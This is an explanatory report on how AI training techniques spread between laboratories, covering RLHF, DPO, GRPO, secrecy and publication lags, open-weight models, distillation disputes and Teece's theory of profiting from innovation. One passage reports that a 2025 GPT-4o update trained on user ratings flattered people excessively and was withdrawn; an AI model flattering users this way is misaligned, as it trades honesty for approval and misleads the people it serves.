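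In January 2023 Demis Hassabis told Time that DeepMind might open Sparrow to a limited group that year, once it was better at things like citing sources. In March, Axios still expected a wider release (*AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky*, 2023), but it never came. According to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, Google's chief executive had told DeepMind to build its own large language model, which became Gemini.

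Hassabis said in an interview that the public's enthusiasm for ChatGPT surprised him (Fulterer, 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*). DeepMind had apparently underestimated demand for a chatbot that still made mistakes.

Other teams in the same group of companies hadn't adopted the technique. Glaese and colleagues noted that Google's chatbot LaMDA, described in detail in early 2022, used supervised learning and ranking instead of reinforcement learning. By then the 2017 paper had been public for more than four years, and half its authors had worked for a sister company of Google.

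### Anthropic

Dario Amodei and Tom Brown left OpenAI with a group of colleagues around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. They have usually given safety as their reason for leaving. A Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima also describes years of quarrels over power and credit.

Anthropic had a working assistant well before ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described it in April 2022. Anthropic updated the reward model and the assistant about once a week with fresh human feedback, which dealt with the problem seen in the Pong experiment.

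Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports Amodei saying that Anthropic kept the assistant private because it feared starting an arms race, and that the decision was "very commercially expensive". This explanation makes Anthropic look good for releasing its assistant after ChatGPT, and the small company may also have lacked the computers to serve millions of people. But the April 2022 paper supports Amodei's claim that the technology was ready.

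The delay didn't do lasting damage. In late May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). RLHF can explain little of that valuation, since all of Anthropic's main rivals were using it by then.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Laboratory | First general assistant trained with RLHF | Chatbot open to the public |
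|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | InstructGPT, January 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Anthropic | Research assistant, April 2022 | Claude, July 2023 (businesses from March) |
| DeepMind | Sparrow, September 2022 | None of its own; Google released Bard in March 2023 |

All three labs presented a working assistant within eight months of one another. They had the same paper to work from, so its publication can't explain why only OpenAI released a chatbot that year.

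Three of the 2017 paper's six authors represented OpenAI, but all three had left by the time ChatGPT came out. Christiano was running a research non-profit, and Amodei and Brown were at Anthropic. OpenAI credited only one of the six on ChatGPT. This was Leike, who had been at DeepMind in 2017 and later helped to lead OpenAI's InstructGPT team. He left in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). Half of the paper's authors have therefore worked at Anthropic, which did not exist when they wrote it.

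The laboratories differed most clearly in how willing they were to let the public use an imperfect chatbot. OpenAI already sold access to its models and had no search business to protect. DeepMind's parent company had one, and Anthropic said it feared what a release would set off. The laboratories also differed in money, staff and computers, so this is far from a controlled comparison. It also covers only people who helped develop the method, so it can't show how much the paper helped everyone else.

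The method would have been hard to keep secret. Two competing laboratories would both have had to stay quiet, and Amodei and Brown would have taken the method with them to Anthropic.

### How outsiders took it up

Other labs were slow to adopt the 2017 paper's method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but moved quickly after OpenAI showed with ChatGPT how well it worked in a product. The method had been public for five years when Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, yet Glaese and colleagues pointed out that the chatbot didn't use reinforcement learning. Eleven months later, after ChatGPT had come out, Meta released Llama 2, an open-weight model that it had trained with RLHF on more than a million human comparisons.

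By then researchers were also making the method cheaper. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic replaced human judgements about harmful answers with those of an AI model working from a written list of principles. People had to read less unpleasant material as a result, and an AI model can compare answers much faster than a contractor.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford, removed the separate reward model. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out, starts from the penalised score in the third step of RLHF. Mathematically, the model that maximises this score on average must satisfy

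r = β × ln(p_new / p_old) + C

where C is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The reward of an answer is therefore built into how much more likely the new model is to write it than the old one. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the gap between two rewards, so C cancels out, and developers can train the language model directly on people's choices.

For example, suppose the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write the answer people chose, and half as likely to write the one they rejected. With β at 0.5, the gap in reward is 0.5 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5) = 0.69, which means a two-thirds chance that people prefer the chosen answer. Training adjusts the model to raise that probability.

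Rafailov and colleagues found that direct preference optimization (DPO) worked about as well as existing forms of RLHF, or better, with hardly any tuning. It suited laboratories that lacked experience with reinforcement learning, which is known to be unstable. But DPO usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and the team did not settle how well it would handle unfamiliar requests.

More variants soon followed, and *InstructionCP* (2024) describes two of them. Identity Policy Optimization (2023) also learns directly from pairs but doesn't assume that a reward model explains people's choices. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (2024) needs only a label for each answer, desirable or undesirable, instead of pairs. Such labels are easier to collect, since a user can give one by clicking a thumbs-up button.

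### RLHF in 2026

RLHF is now one of several stages of training. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so developers can reward correct answers without human feedback. Human preferences still matter for tone, length, helpfulness and the handling of harmful requests. The leading companies disclose little about their current methods, so it is unclear how much they still rely on comparisons made by people rather than by AI.

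Open projects are easier to examine. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe published in September, uses RLHF to produce its finished model and aims for concise, helpful and harmless answers. This stage needed no new human judgements, because the prompts came from a dataset that Anthropic had released with its 2022 assistant and an openly available reward model supplied all the scores. However, training on the unfiltered prompts made the model noticeably worse at coding. *PS-PPO* (2026) reduces the computation and memory that RLHF requires, partly so that academic groups can use it on models that reason at length.

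A company with many users can still collect far more feedback than an open project, but more feedback doesn't always make a better model. In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's users. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI concluded that the ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

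## Does secrecy keep a lead for longer than publication?

Researchers published all five main techniques described above, so those cases can't show whether secrecy would have protected a lead for longer. Other AI developers have kept part or all of a method to themselves. OpenAI explained how it built GPT-3 but didn't release the model, and it revealed very little about how it trained o1, its first reasoning model. DeepMind waited more than seven months to publish the details of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Each time, another group matched the result or came fairly close within about seven months of hearing about it. Secrecy seems to protect a lead for longer when rivals don't know there is anything to copy.

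### GPT-3

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The paper described the model's design, training process and hyperparameters, which are settings developers choose before training, such as the number of layers. OpenAI withheld the model's parameters, training code and data, and let outsiders use GPT-3 only through an online service.

Ben Cottier, who also led *Who is leading in AI?*, spent about 500 hours studying how long others took to build a model similar to GPT-3. For Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, he examined nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts, more than half of whom had worked on large language models. He counted a model as a replica only if its developers had trained it from scratch with the same design and it scored within 2 per cent of GPT-3 on the same tests.

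DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful replica, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper. It only just counted as successful, since it scored about 2 per cent below GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but produced only a much smaller model.

Neither lag measures how long it took to work out what OpenAI had done. DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, so the seven months don't include all of its work. It also kept Gopher secret until December 2021, which made OpenAI's lead look longer than it was. Meta took about 78 days to produce OPT-175B, so most of the 23 months had passed before the project started.

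Waiting made it much cheaper for Meta to replicate GPT-3. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B. Including experiments and failed runs, the estimates are about $49 million and $6 million. Much of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, and Meta also used training software that Nvidia had released. Keeping the GPT-3 paper secret would not have stopped chips from improving.

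Cottier estimates that, without the papers, rivals would have needed about six more months to build an equally capable model or to discover the scaling laws behind it, the formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more parameters, data and compute. His 90 per cent interval runs from one month to 18. This estimate is his most useful number for a decision about publishing, but he warns that many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

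Most of those six months would have come from a single insight. In Cottier's account, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers, but hadn't realised how useful such a model would be or how predictably it would improve with size. The details in the paper mattered less. He estimates that knowing all the hyperparameters saves a replicator about 8 per cent of the compute. OpenAI would probably have revealed the main insight even without a paper, because interest in GPT-3 surged when people began posting what they had made with the online service.

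### AlphaFold 2 and 3

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists had spent decades trying to predict that shape from the order of the amino acids. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest on this problem by a wide margin. DeepMind outlined the system but didn't yet publish its code or exact design.

A group at the University of Washington used the outline to build its own system, RoseTTAFold. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the group knew that AlphaFold 2 compared each protein with related sequences, used attention and produced the structure with a single trained system, but didn't know the specific architecture or training methods. The RoseTTAFold paper came out on 15 July 2021, about seven months after the contest, and DeepMind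 published its full method the same day.

RoseTTAFold was good but clearly less accurate. On the contest's proteins it had an average TM-score of 80.3, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. A perfect prediction scores 100. The score is 100 times the average, over all the amino acids, of

1 / (1 + (d / d₀)²)

where d is the distance between an amino acid's predicted and true positions. The scale d₀ grows with the length of the protein and is about 4.6 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) for a chain of 150. If every amino acid in such a chain were equally far out, AlphaFold 2's score would mean an error of about 1.5 ångströms and RoseTTAFold's an error of about 2.3. DeepMind therefore still had a real lead when it chose to publish.

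DeepMind did roughly the reverse with AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, publishing the method straight away but withholding the code and parameters. The system could also predict how proteins bind to DNA and small molecules such as drugs, which made it valuable to pharmaceutical companies, including DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs. Outsiders could use it only through a website that limited the number of predictions and barred commercial work. Many scientists protested, and several groups set out to rebuild it.

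The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 that September, four months after the paper. In the company's own tests, Chai-1 placed small molecules correctly 77 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for AlphaFold 3. In November, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, which anyone could use commercially. DeepMind had opened its code to academics a few days earlier. Companies barred from using AlphaFold 3 had a strong reason to want a substitute, so the restriction probably shortened DeepMind's lead as well as protecting it.

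### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, which helps most with mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that the results improved with more training and more time to reason before answering. It didn't describe the training procedure, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, which made copying harder.

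The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with open weights and a paper on the method. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier and released the finished version in December. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a difficult American mathematics competition and o1 scored 79.2 per cent, but o1 remained ahead on graduate-level science questions.

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one problem, and a program scores each of them. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

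A = (r − m) / s

where r is the answer's score, and m and s are the average and the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the model writes eight answers and gets two right, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The model learns most from a right answer when right answers are rare. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, it learns nothing from the problem.

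DeepSeek published GRPO, an important part of R1's method, in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, so R1 was not simply a reconstruction of OpenAI's secret. The release of o1 probably convinced DeepSeek that the approach was worth pursuing on a larger scale.

It also took fairly little compute to try. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1 took ten times that. The figure for o1 is speculative, since it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added relatively little training. By Epoch's figures, about four-fifths of R1's compute went into the ordinary language model underneath. A laboratory that already had such a model could add reasoning with a small part of the total compute, whereas anyone copying GPT-3 had to do the whole training run. Epoch's essay also mentions a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

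OpenAI's lead looks much longer if it is counted from before o1's release. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months before releasing it, because an early version known as Q* existed by November 2023. From then until R1, OpenAI was ahead for about 14 months. The comparison isn't quite fair, since an early research result is not a finished model, and the press was already reporting rumours about Q* that November. But it suggests that OpenAI held its lead longer by hiding its capabilities than by hiding its methods. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about this kind of training, which would mean it had a valuable secret without realising it.

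### Papers, hiring and gossip

When a company publishes a technique, its closest rivals may already know it. In March 2022 DeepMind published new scaling laws, named after its model Chinchilla, for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Cottier estimates that following them cut the compute needed for a model like GPT-3 to about a third. According to Buck, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla laws before DeepMind published them. If so, DeepMind lost little of its advantage over those two companies by publishing, and the paper mainly helped everyone else.

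Companies can also publish late. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. Cottier thinks both delays slowed other developers significantly, though he didn't estimate by how much.

Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to American employment records for 42,000 AI researchers and found that the share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. Pay is one likely reason, since by 2021 the top 1 per cent in industry earned about $1.9 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the top 1 per cent in universities.

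Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65 per cent fewer papers a year, relative to the others, and receiving more than six times as many patents. Patents rose from a low base, and the chance of receiving any in a given year increased by only 6 percentage points. The fall in papers matters more for the spread of techniques. Each move to industry keeps some of a researcher's future ideas out of the open literature and gives a company the skills the researcher developed at university.

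These data end in 2021 and don't cover moves between AI companies, which is how a company's own secrets would leave. The evidence on those moves is mostly individual cases, such as the transformer authors who left Google and, more recently, John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2. Axios counts his move from DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026 as a genuine defection between laboratories and points out that one prominent hire can attract others. Anthropic didn't need to hire him to learn how AlphaFold 2 works, because DeepMind had published that almost five years earlier. His experience of unpublished work at Google may be worth more, but nobody outside the two companies can say how much.

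Hiring doesn't necessarily help the laboratories that are behind. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Leading companies can therefore gain knowledge by hiring from their rivals more easily than they lose it.

Information also leaks through conversation. Buck says he often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another. His median guess is that working inside a leading company is as useful as knowing now what outsiders will know in two and a half months, and the employees he asked tended to agree. His guess was about information that helps make AI safe, and he is unusually well connected. Copying a training method would take more detail than gossip usually provides. Still, if insiders are only a few months ahead of a well-informed outsider, there can't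 be many large secrets of the kind Buck had in mind.

### The open-weight lag

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its architecture and build on it, and developers often publish much of the training method too. The leading companies can also study these models, so techniques can spread to them as well as from them. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a rough, ongoing measure of how long a lead lasts.

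Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models in the world by four months on average between January and late May 2026. It combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it finds the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model, and measures the time since then. To allow for uncertainty, it redraws the test results at random many times and recalculates the scores. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these redraws.

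That is a lenient standard. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the average gap is six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

Epoch's method may understate the gap for other reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more to the public tests. Companies also don't always release their best models, and the index can't include a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

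Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, down from six to ten months for earlier models. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. A lead of four to seven months looks typical for 2026.

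The lag has not changed dramatically. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The leading companies became much more secretive about their methods over those years. If secrecy were very effective, the gap should have grown more. But open-weight developers were also getting better funded and had another way to catch up.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In its original form, the smaller model learns from all the probabilities the larger one assigns. If the larger model gives "river" a 70 per cent chance of being the next word, "canal" 20 per cent and "money" 1 per cent, the smaller one learns that "canal" was a reasonable choice, which a single finished sentence would not show. A company that sells access to a model usually provides only the finished text, so rivals have to train their models on that.

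Training smaller models on a larger model's answers works surprisingly well. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 of R1's worked answers, or roughly 4 billion tokens (words and parts of words). Epoch AI lists the results on three tests.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME) | General mathematics (MATH) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
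| 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's ability at general mathematics but scored less than half as high as R1 on harder competition problems. Some tests can therefore make a distilled model look much closer to the original than it is.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It alleged that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

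Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and collected its models' outputs. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. It told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case involving its most powerful model classes, Fable and Mythos.

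The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported on the February accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. After several American agencies made similar accusations in September, China's commerce ministry called them groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

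Anthropic agrees that companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models. The dispute is over using false accounts to distill a competitor's. Anthropic used internet addresses and account data to attribute the February campaigns, and it said some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That would be strong evidence, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter and used the same post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

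Distillation seems to have mattered more for some companies than for others. Epoch's essay assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax at least 100 billion tokens, far more than DeepSeek needed to train its small reasoning models, and DeepSeek only 1.5 billion from its 150,000 exchanges. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the American agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation had contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. Epoch's author guesses that it can reduce the compute a laboratory needs severalfold.

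Distillation weakens the protection of a trade secret. By training on the answers of an originator's model, a rival can acquire some of what a secret method produces without learning the method. The originator can hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did, or ban suspicious accounts, but it can't sell access to the model without revealing its answers.

### Knowing that it works

A laboratory's success also helps its rivals by showing them that the same effort is likely to succeed. Epoch's essay compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did it. RoseTTAFold and R1 both fit this pattern, although their developers also had some hints about the method.

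RLHF gives cleaner evidence, because the method was public throughout, yet Meta adopted it only after ChatGPT showed how popular a model trained with it could be.

### Comparing the lags

| Originator's work | What outsiders had | What followed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Method and some code | Google's photo search | Just over 6 months |
| Transformer, 2017 | Method and code | OpenAI's GPT-1 | 12 months |
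| RLHF, 2017 | Method | Meta's Llama 2 | 6 years |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Method, but not the model | Gopher, a better model | 7 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Method, but not the model | OPT-175B, a replica | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | An outline | RoseTTAFold, less accurate | About 7 months |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Method, but no code or model at first | Chai-1 and Boltz-1 | 4 and 6 months |
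| o1, September 2024 | Results and a hint | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months |
| Leading closed models, early 2026 | Mostly the models' outputs | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |

The lags in the table don't all measure the same thing. For the three oldest techniques, the lag is the time until another company used the idea, while for most of the others it is the time until someone matched a particular result. This makes it hard to conclude that secrecy made no difference or backfired, even though the longest lag belongs to a published technique and o1, whose method OpenAI withheld, has one of the shortest.

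The companies that kept their methods secret also did so later, when AI was a much larger business. By 2024, many well-funded laboratories were watching OpenAI closely and could start work within days. Hardly anyone was in that position in 2017. If OpenAI had published o1's method, R1 might have arrived in two months instead of four, and the table does not rule that out.

Compute and motive explain much of the rest. Few organisations could afford to replicate GPT-3 in 2020, and few had a reason to copy an ageing model exactly. By contrast, reasoning was cheap to add to an existing model, and drug companies badly wanted a model like AlphaFold 3 that they were allowed to use. Cottier's six-month estimate for GPT-3 is meant to isolate the effect of publication from such influences, so it is more relevant here than any of the observed lags, despite its wide interval.

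The table also leaves out every secret that nobody has matched or discovered. A breakthrough like o1 is conspicuous because customers see what it can do. A better way of choosing training data might only make a model a little cheaper or more reliable, and rivals wouldn't know whether to credit the data, the chips or good engineering. Many small advantages like this could keep a company ahead for years. Buck doubts that the leading companies have many such advantages, because open-weight models stay fairly close despite being trained with less compute and worse data. But he adds that distillation makes their developers' methods look better than they are.

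A company can also lose its lead while its method is still secret. DeepSeek's R1 caught up with o1 even though OpenAI has never fully explained how it trained o1, and outsiders still can't tell how closely the two training methods resemble each other.

Almost all of these routes depend on the originator releasing something. Buck expects competition to keep pushing companies to release new models quickly, unless one of them gets far enough ahead by using its own AI to speed up its research. That company could keep its best models for internal use. Rivals would then have no outputs to distil and might not know what the models could do. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model, it still published test results about a month after it began using the model internally. A company that published nothing might keep its lead much longer than four to seven months.

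## Why do originators in other industries lose out, and does the explanation fit AI?

David Teece gave the best-known explanation for why companies in other industries lose the benefit of their inventions. He argued in 1986 that when an invention is easy to copy, most of the profit goes to whoever has the other things needed to sell it. This explains fairly well why the universities that invented AI techniques earned little from them. It explains Google's case less well, because Google had nearly everything it needed to profit from the transformer, yet OpenAI released the first popular chatbot.

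### Teece's argument

Teece starts with how hard an invention is to copy. If patents or secrecy keep rivals out, the inventor has time to correct a poor design and to build, buy or hire whatever else it needs. He thinks such strong protection is rare.

If copying is easy, the outcome depends on whether the industry has settled on a standard design. Until it has, companies compete over designs, and the inventor may choose badly. De Havilland's Comet jet entered airline service about six years before Boeing's 707, but it had technical and commercial flaws, and De Havilland had already committed too much to production to switch to a design like Boeing's. A rival can also copy the basic idea, improve on it and set the standard.

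Once a standard design exists, companies compete mainly on price, and complementary assets such as factories and sales networks start to matter more. Some of these assets are generic, such as most of the equipment for making running shoes, and many companies can supply them. Others are specialised, such as the repair shops equipped for Mazda's rotary engine. The shops and the engine depended on each other. An inventor can hire generic assets on ordinary terms, but the owner of a scarce specialised asset can demand a large share of the profit. If anyone could copy the invention and one company controlled all the specialised assets it needed, that company might take the whole profit.

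An inventor in this position should get hold of the scarce assets before its rivals do, but it may lack the time or money. It can look for a partner instead, though the partner may learn the technology and become a competitor.

### How EMI lost the scanner business

Teece's main example is EMI, the British company that invented the CAT scanner. In the late 1960s, EMI engineer Godfrey Hounsfield displayed a scan of a pig's brain, and clinical tests later showed that the method worked on people. The scanner was far more complicated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training, support and repairs. EMI couldn't provide these itself and was slow to realise how much they mattered.

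Two American companies, General Electric and Technicare, already sold medical equipment and had a reputation for good service. Once EMI's scanner was on sale, they could take it apart and copy its main features. General Electric began taking orders in 1976, three years after EMI's American launch. Technicare had overtaken EMI by 1978, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in October 1979. That year, the collapse of its scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another British company, Thorn, which later sold the scanner business to General Electric.

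The market also shrank after 1977, when the American government began requiring hospitals to get approval for expensive equipment, but this affected EMI's rivals as well. EMI's patents still had some value, since courts upheld some of its claims and it went on receiving royalties. Teece thinks EMI could probably have got the skills it lacked by partnering with a company like Siemens. If so, EMI failed partly because it didn't look for a partner in time.

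### How easy is copying?

In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Mansfield tried to measure the cost and time needed to copy a new product. He and his colleagues collected figures on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. On average, a copy cost about 65 per cent as much as the original and took about 70 per cent as long. But for about half the products, copying cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent as much as the original. For one in seven, it cost at least as much, often because the inventor had practical knowledge that its patents didn't reveal.

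Information about an innovation reaches rivals before they can finish copying it. In a separate study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research executives how long it took to copy innovations in their industries. For a major new product without a patent, the typical answer was one to three years in 89 of 129 industries, and a year or less in only 25.

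AI seems easier to copy than most manufactured goods. DeepSeek roughly matched o1 four months after OpenAI previewed it. By Ben Cottier's estimates, Meta's copy of GPT-3 cost about an eighth as much as the original. That isn't quite comparable with Mansfield's 65 per cent, because Mansfield included the cost of factories and marketing, and much of Meta's saving came from better chips.

Patents gave originators limited protection. Competitors copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products in Mansfield's sample within four years. Companies estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of copying by 11 per cent, although the figure was about 30 per cent for drugs. Levin and colleagues explain that it is easy to check whether two molecules are identical, but much harder to decide whether parts of two complex machines do the same job in the same way. In this respect, a neural network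 is more like a complex machine than a molecule.

### What companies rely on instead

Levin and colleagues also asked executives to rate ways of protecting the profit from a new product on a scale of 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Cohen, Nelson and Walsh asked American manufacturers a similar question in 1994 for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). They asked each laboratory for what share of its innovations each method had worked, and 1,478 laboratories answered.

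| Way of protecting a new product | Levin and colleagues (out of 7) | Cohen and colleagues (share of innovations) |
|---|---|---|
| Head start over rivals | 5.41 | 52.8% |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 51.0% |
| Manufacturing skills and facilities | Not asked | 45.6% |
| Sales and service | 5.59 | 42.7% |
| Patents | 4.33 | 34.8% |

A head start scored well in both surveys, while secrecy rose from last place in the first to roughly level with a head start in the second. The surveys used different scales and samples. Cohen and colleagues still found the rise when they compared only large firms in the same industries, but they didn't know what caused it.

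Secrecy worked best for new processes, which customers never see. An AI training method is such a process, because the public can use a chatbot without learning how its maker trained it. However, distillation lets rivals copy some of the results.

Cohen and colleagues also found that industries that relied on a head start tended to rely on sales, service and manufacturing too. They took this as support for Teece, since a head start is worth more to a company that can use it to sell something. But their evidence consists only of the opinions of research managers in manufacturing, few of whom would have considered giving a technique away.

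Patents had another use in industries such as electronics, where one product may involve many companies' inventions. Companies there collected patents largely to bargain with rivals and discourage lawsuits. Google's transformer patents may serve the same purpose.

### Does it pay to be first?

Moving first has advantages that Teece's losers didn't manage to use. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes three that the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery identified in 1988. The first company can stay ahead in technology, take scarce resources such as the best sites or distributors, and win customers' loyalty. But their paper, *First Movers Advantages* (1988), also lists four advantages of arriving late. Latecomers can benefit from the pioneer's spending, wait until it is clear what customers want, and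 adopt newer technology. They may also face a pioneer that is slow to change.

Early studies found a strong advantage for pioneers, with an average market share of about 30 per cent. But those studies left out pioneers that had gone out of business, and some relied on companies to say whether they had been pioneers. In one widely used database, 52 per cent said they had. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead identified the first company to sell each product from books and magazines, many of them written at the time. In 36 product categories, 47 per cent of the pioneers had failed and only 11 per cent still led. The pioneers' average market share was 10 per cent, or 19 per cent excluding the failures.

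The companies that led a market when it first grew quickly did much better. They had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, yet only 8 per cent had failed, and their average market share was 28 per cent. However, Golder and Tellis defined these companies by their early success, so their continued success is not surprising and doesn't mean that a company can succeed simply by waiting.

Golder and Tellis also distinguish the inventor of a technology from the first company to sell a product based on it. Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI was the early leader in chatbots. By their figures, OpenAI's position is usually much better than Google's. Still, ChatGPT's share of American chatbot prompts fell sharply in the first half of 2026, so its users' loyalty is limited.

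### Who can use a published technique?

Copying takes skill even when the instructions are public. Executives surveyed by Levin and colleagues rated doing their own research as the best way to learn about a rival's new product, at 5.0 out of 7. They rated hiring the rival's researchers at about 4.1, and gave reading publications or attending technical meetings about the same score.

In the late 1980s, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a company's own research produces inventions and also teaches its staff enough to understand and use other people's. They called this ability absorptive capacity. Companies therefore have a reason to do research even when they can't keep the results to themselves, because a company without researchers would struggle to use what others publish.

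Google could build its own versions of AlexNet within months because it already had engineers who trained large networks. OpenAI was similarly well placed to use the transformer paper. Publication therefore helps an originator's strongest rivals most. But an originator with good researchers also gains from what others publish. Google's transformer, for example, built on other researchers' published work on attention.

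### Applying Teece to generative AI

*Old Moats for New Models*, by the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, is the fullest attempt to apply Teece's argument to foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which other companies build products. The economists think patents protect these models poorly, and that secrecy and practical skill protect them better. Training a model takes judgement that engineers acquire by trial and error. The economists compare this to early genetic engineering, which spread slowly because people had to learn it from its pioneers. But they don't expect secrecy to keep capable newcomers out for good.

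They expect complementary assets to do that, and they list six:

- computers for training
- the means to run models for many users
- safety procedures
- tests for measuring performance
- training data that isn't public
- feedback from users that improves the model

They predicted that a few companies would control foundation models, while most newcomers would have to build applications on top of them.

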